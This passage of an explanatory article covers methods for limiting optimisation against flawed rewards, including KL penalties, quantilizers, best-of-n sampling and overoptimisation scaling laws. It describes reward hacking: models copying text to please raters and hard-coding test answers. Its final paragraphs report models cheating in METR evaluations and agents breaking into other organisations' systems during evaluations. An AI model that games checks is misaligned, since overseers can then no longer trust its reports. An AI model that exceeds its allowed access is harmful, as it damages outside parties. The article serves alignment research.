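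Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It kept the model's outputs varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model was accurate. For the fiction, it was also part of the task, because people judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without the penalty, the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

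These reasons are practical, and the paper does not present the penalty as a form of mild optimisation. It credits the KL constraint to earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues and cites no paper on quantilizers. Paul Christiano, a co-author, had contributed ideas to MIRI's agenda, so the group may have known about quantilizers, but nothing in the paper suggests that the penalty came from them. Three years later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* cited Taylor's paper among several proposals for reducing overoptimisation.

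The penalty can keep a model's text fluent, but it can't correct a mistaken reward. In one case, a bug in a code change reversed the sign of the reward but still kept the model close to natural language. The researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else, whatever the prompt. Training ran overnight while the researchers slept, and they discovered the problem only when it had finished.

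### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling limits optimisation without further training of the language model. The model writes n answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely as it is in a single sample. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limit, so Taylor's bound on hidden costs also applies to best-of-n.

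A quantilizer with a q of 0.01 always picks from the top 1% of answers, whereas the best of 100 samples falls in the top 1% only about 63% of the time. Best-of-n therefore stays closer to the reference model. Its KL divergence is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is 3.6 nats when n is 100. The quantilizer's KL divergence is ln(1/q), or 4.6 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the best-of-n formula is an upper bound, and the true figure can be much lower. If a model has only two possible answers and they are equally likely, its KL divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats, however many samples it draws.

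A limit on KL divergence gives a weaker guarantee than a limit on how much more likely each answer can become. KL divergence is an average, so a policy can use nearly all of the permitted divergence on a single answer. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL divergence, which was 10 nats for cheerful fiction. Suppose the reference model gives a disastrous answer one time in a million. The table shows how likely that answer could become under three methods with a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

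| Method | Highest possible probability of the disastrous answer |
|---|---|
| Quantilizer with q = 1/22,000 | 2.2% |
| Best of 60,000 samples | 5.8% |
| Any policy within 10 nats of the reference model | 76% |

The last figure is a worst case, in which the reward model gives the disastrous answer a far higher score than anything else.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI made the first systematic measurement of this effect in 2022. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used this "gold" model's comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the proxy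 and gold scores.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d × (a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (a − b × ln d)

The numbers a and b depend on the method and on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, for example, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, and returns to zero at 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. The formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats.

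The pattern is clear only when averaged over many questions. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", for example, the best of 10 answers was a sponge. The best of 100 was a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a lower gold score. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score slightly above the sponge's.

Larger reward models and more training data both raised the peak gold score, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started with a higher score. The two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for both. This is some evidence against the fear that more capable models will exploit a flawed reward faster,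 but it covers only two model sizes. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, and those changes also add to its KL divergence. The same KL divergence can therefore mean very different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. When they compared the methods by proxy score instead, the results looked much more alike.

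"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that a larger KL penalty made training settle earlier, but at any given KL divergence the gold score was no better than without a penalty. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, which MIRI's agenda had listed as a partial example of mild optimisation. Because the penalty also widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, the paper's other experiments did not use one. The paper cautions that this result might depend on the training settings.

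A developer can also collect new comparisons during training and retrain the reward model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had proposed a similar remedy for incomplete objectives. If the language model covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model at each, and a and b stay the same, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts that the final gold score will be b × d × ln k higher than with a single stage. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expected it to fail if the stages became too short.

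The gold model can't reveal errors that people make in their ratings. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts, people preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. But the model copied whole sentences from the post 71% of the time. Copying is an easy way to avoid mistakes, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters checked for copying as a shortcut. The ratings were a poor proxy for what the researchers wanted.

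### What later measurements added

Some developers now train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimise too. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods well when GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score. Adding a correction for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

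Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the KL limit should depend on the amount of data used to train the reward model. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A data set of M comparisons contains at most 2M different answers and reveals nothing about any others. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, and K is the limit on KL divergence, the average improvement in true reward is at most

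σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

With p at 1% and 30,000 comparisons, the second term in the brackets is 6.4, so a limit above 6.4 nats can't raise this ceiling. With 300,000 comparisons, the term is 8.7. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation.

They tested the prediction about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A formula based on the square root of ln M accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation in the highest gold score. The evidence for the square root itself is weaker, because ln M alone fitted about as well for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when that proxy's training data contained random errors.

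Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and an idealised version of the KL-penalised policy, so they have not yet tested the formula on actual reinforcement learning or human ratings. Their formula gives a ceiling on the true reward. This ceiling levels off as K grows, so it doesn't explain why the true reward falls when optimisation continues.

These experiments partly answer the claim by Maier and colleagues that nobody can calculate in advance where optimisation will start to do harm. Researchers with a gold model can find the peak and predict roughly how it moves, but developers without one have to estimate the peak from human ratings, which may share the reward model's mistakes.

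### Rare but enormous errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether a KL penalty can protect against a flawed reward. They treated the proxy reward as the sum of the true value and an error, and found that the answer depends largely on how often very large errors occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a given value falls more slowly than exponentially as that value rises, so very large values are rare but not extremely rare.

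Suppose the reference model's rewards have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance that an answer has a reward above t is 1/t³. Suppose also that a policy behaves like the reference model, except that it gives an answer with a reward above t with probability 10/t. Its average reward is then higher by more than 10, however large t is. Its KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.15 nats if t is 1,000, and only about 0.002 nats if t is 100,000. If the reference model's rewards followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

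If the enormous rewards come from errors, the policy's answers are no more useful than before. It almost always gives an ordinary answer, and on rare occasions gives one that the reward model scores far too highly. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although the policy in their theorem is useless rather than harmful. They proved that such policies exist, but training will not necessarily produce one.

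They obtained a similar result for an agent that picks at random among answers whose reward exceeds a threshold. They suggested this as a model of a satisficer, but it also describes a quantilizer. If errors in the reward are independent of true value and have much heavier tails, raising the threshold eventually returns the average true value to that of the reference model. A quantilizer with a very small q would then be no more useful than plain imitation.

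If the true value and the error are independent and both have light tails, relaxing the penalty raises the average true value without limit, provided that the true value has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. They also searched for sequences of text that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would reward unusually highly. The highest-scoring sequence received 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers, but the reference model was extremely unlikely to produce it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would diverge from the reference model by more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

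Gao and colleagues observed overoptimisation, although light-tailed, independent errors should not cause it. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent of quality. Suppose the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A reward model scores answers perfectly if they are more than one standard deviation from the average, but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on the rest. The very highest scores then come almost entirely from errors on mediocre answers, so strong optimisation selects those answers. The errors are not heavy-tailed, and they average zero at every level of quality.

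A reward with an upper limit prevents the heavy-tailed failure but can create a different error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI that trades shares. Real profits and losses are heavy-tailed, so an agent whose reward is capped has no reason to care how large an enormous gain or loss is.

### A reference model that only imitates

The KL penalty is reassuring only if the reference model is safe. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell (2024) considered a reference model that has learned to imitate a trusted person. They described quantilization as a closely related approach.

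Limiting a policy's KL divergence from a learned imitation of a person may not keep the policy close to the person. If the imitator sometimes takes an action that the person never would, a policy that copies the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite one from the person. Quantilizers have the same weakness when their base distribution is a learned imitation.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which uses Solomonoff's method of weighting every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. The argument runs as follows:

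1. Some event has never happened in the imitator's experience.
2. One hypothesis is that the person will go on behaving normally after the event. Another is that the person will then start to maximise the agent's reward. Both fit all the evidence so far.
3. If the event and the reward are easy to describe, the second hypothesis takes only slightly more code than the first, so the imitator must give it some weight.
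4. An agent trained with a KL penalty can wait for the event and then act on the second hypothesis. The cost depends only on how little weight the imitator gave it.

If the second hypothesis takes 20 extra bits, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the weight of the first. The agent's penalty for acting on it is then at most about 14 nats over its entire life, even if the person would never behave that way.

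More training data helps surprisingly little. Each new experience rules out only the events that occur in it, so some simple events still have never happened. Cohen and colleagues proved that, as experience accumulates, the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous training sets.

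The theorem assumes an agent clever enough to find a policy with nearly the highest possible reward, and an imitator that no computer can run. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that present systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way. They also fine-tuned a language model with a KL penalty towards Mixtral, a model trained to predict text. The fine-tuned model exploited the probability that Mixtral still gave to simple behaviour, with results they describe as bad but not catastrophic. The experiment supports their claim about imitators, but they note that it doesn't test whether the policies with the highest reward are simple.

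Researchers have proposed training an agent alongside a model that imitates a person and asks for help when it is unsure what that person would do. The agent could then take only actions that the imitator is confident the person might take. The ideal version of this imitator is impossible to compute, so the researchers could not test it.

### Other measures of distance

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, kept the idea of staying near a base policy but measured the distance differently. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally, but a system that controls some of the cars may raise the average speed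 while making commutes longer.

Their first change was to compare the situations two policies reach, as well as the actions they take. Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 decisions a day, and the first is whether to enter a restricted building. The base policy enters one time in a hundred. A policy that always enters, and otherwise acts as the base policy would, differs in only that decision, so its KL divergence from the base policy is 4.6 nats for the day, or about 0.005 nats per decision. Yet under this policy the robot spends the whole day in a building that the base policy seldom enters.

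Their second change was to replace KL divergence with χ² divergence, which penalises large increases in probability much more heavily. A quantilizer with a q of 0.01 has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and a χ² divergence of 99. Halving q adds only 0.7 nats to the KL divergence but raises the χ² divergence to 199.

If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, then

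true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. If r is 0.8 and χ² is 4, the proxy score has to rise by more than 1.2 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any improvement in the true reward. A weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty. However, designers can't measure r exactly because they don't know the true reward.

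Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and a language model trained on human preferences. In all four, penalising differences in the situations reached gave a higher true reward than penalising differences in actions. The χ² version was less sensitive to penalty size than the KL version and often performed better.

Kwa and colleagues point out that comparing situations instead of actions does not solve the problem of heavy tails if the measure is still KL divergence. Using the χ² divergence instead can help. In the earlier example, as t rises from 1,000 to 100,000, the KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.002 nats, but the χ² divergence rises from about 100,000 to about 10 million. A policy that seeks rare, enormous rewards therefore receives a larger penalty as those rewards get rarer. This protection depends on the rewards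 having finite variance.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a reasonable proxy. Robust optimisation means optimising for the worst case among the possibilities left open, much as Taylor prepared for an adversary who could choose the hidden costs. Aouad and colleagues mention two other remedies: combining several reward models and using deliberately pessimistic estimates of reward.

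### Tasks that a program can check

By 2025, developers were using much more reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code that must pass tests. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty for diverging from a model trained only to predict text, but some later recipes left this penalty out. DAPO (2025) did so on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway.

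One of the original reasons for the penalty was that a reward model may become unreliable on text unlike its training data. That reason is weaker for checkable tasks, because a program that compares an answer with the correct number works equally well however strange the reasoning looks. Even without the penalty, common training methods restrict how much the policy can change in each update, although many small updates can add up to a large change.

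The check is still a proxy if it doesn't cover everything the developer wants. Suppose a program has to sort any list, but the tests use only three lists. A model can pass by storing the three sorted lists in its code. Both this trick and a real solution get the full reward of 1. A reward that can't exceed 1 rules out the failure Kwa and colleagues described, but it doesn't favour the real solution over the trick.

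How often the trained model cheats then depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. On an easy task, a reference model might write a real solution half the time and use the trick 1% of the time. If training restricted it to answers that pass, while keeping their relative proportions, it would cheat about 2% of the time. On a hard task, it might find a real solution once in a thousand attempts and still use the trick 1% of the time. The same training would then make it cheat about 91% of the time. The KL-penalised policy approaches these proportions as β approaches zero, and a quantilizer matches them exactly if q equals the reference model's chance of passing. Both methods preserve the reference model's ratio of honest to dishonest successes.

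Cheating of this kind now affects measurements of what models can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, and METR did not consider the figures robust. For example, suppose a model honestly completes 40% of eight-hour tasks and passes another 20% by cheating. Its time horizon is above eight hours if cheating counts as success, because it then passes 60% of those tasks, but below eight hours if cheating counts as failure.

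Later that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during evaluations, and both companies temporarily paused part of their reinforcement learning.
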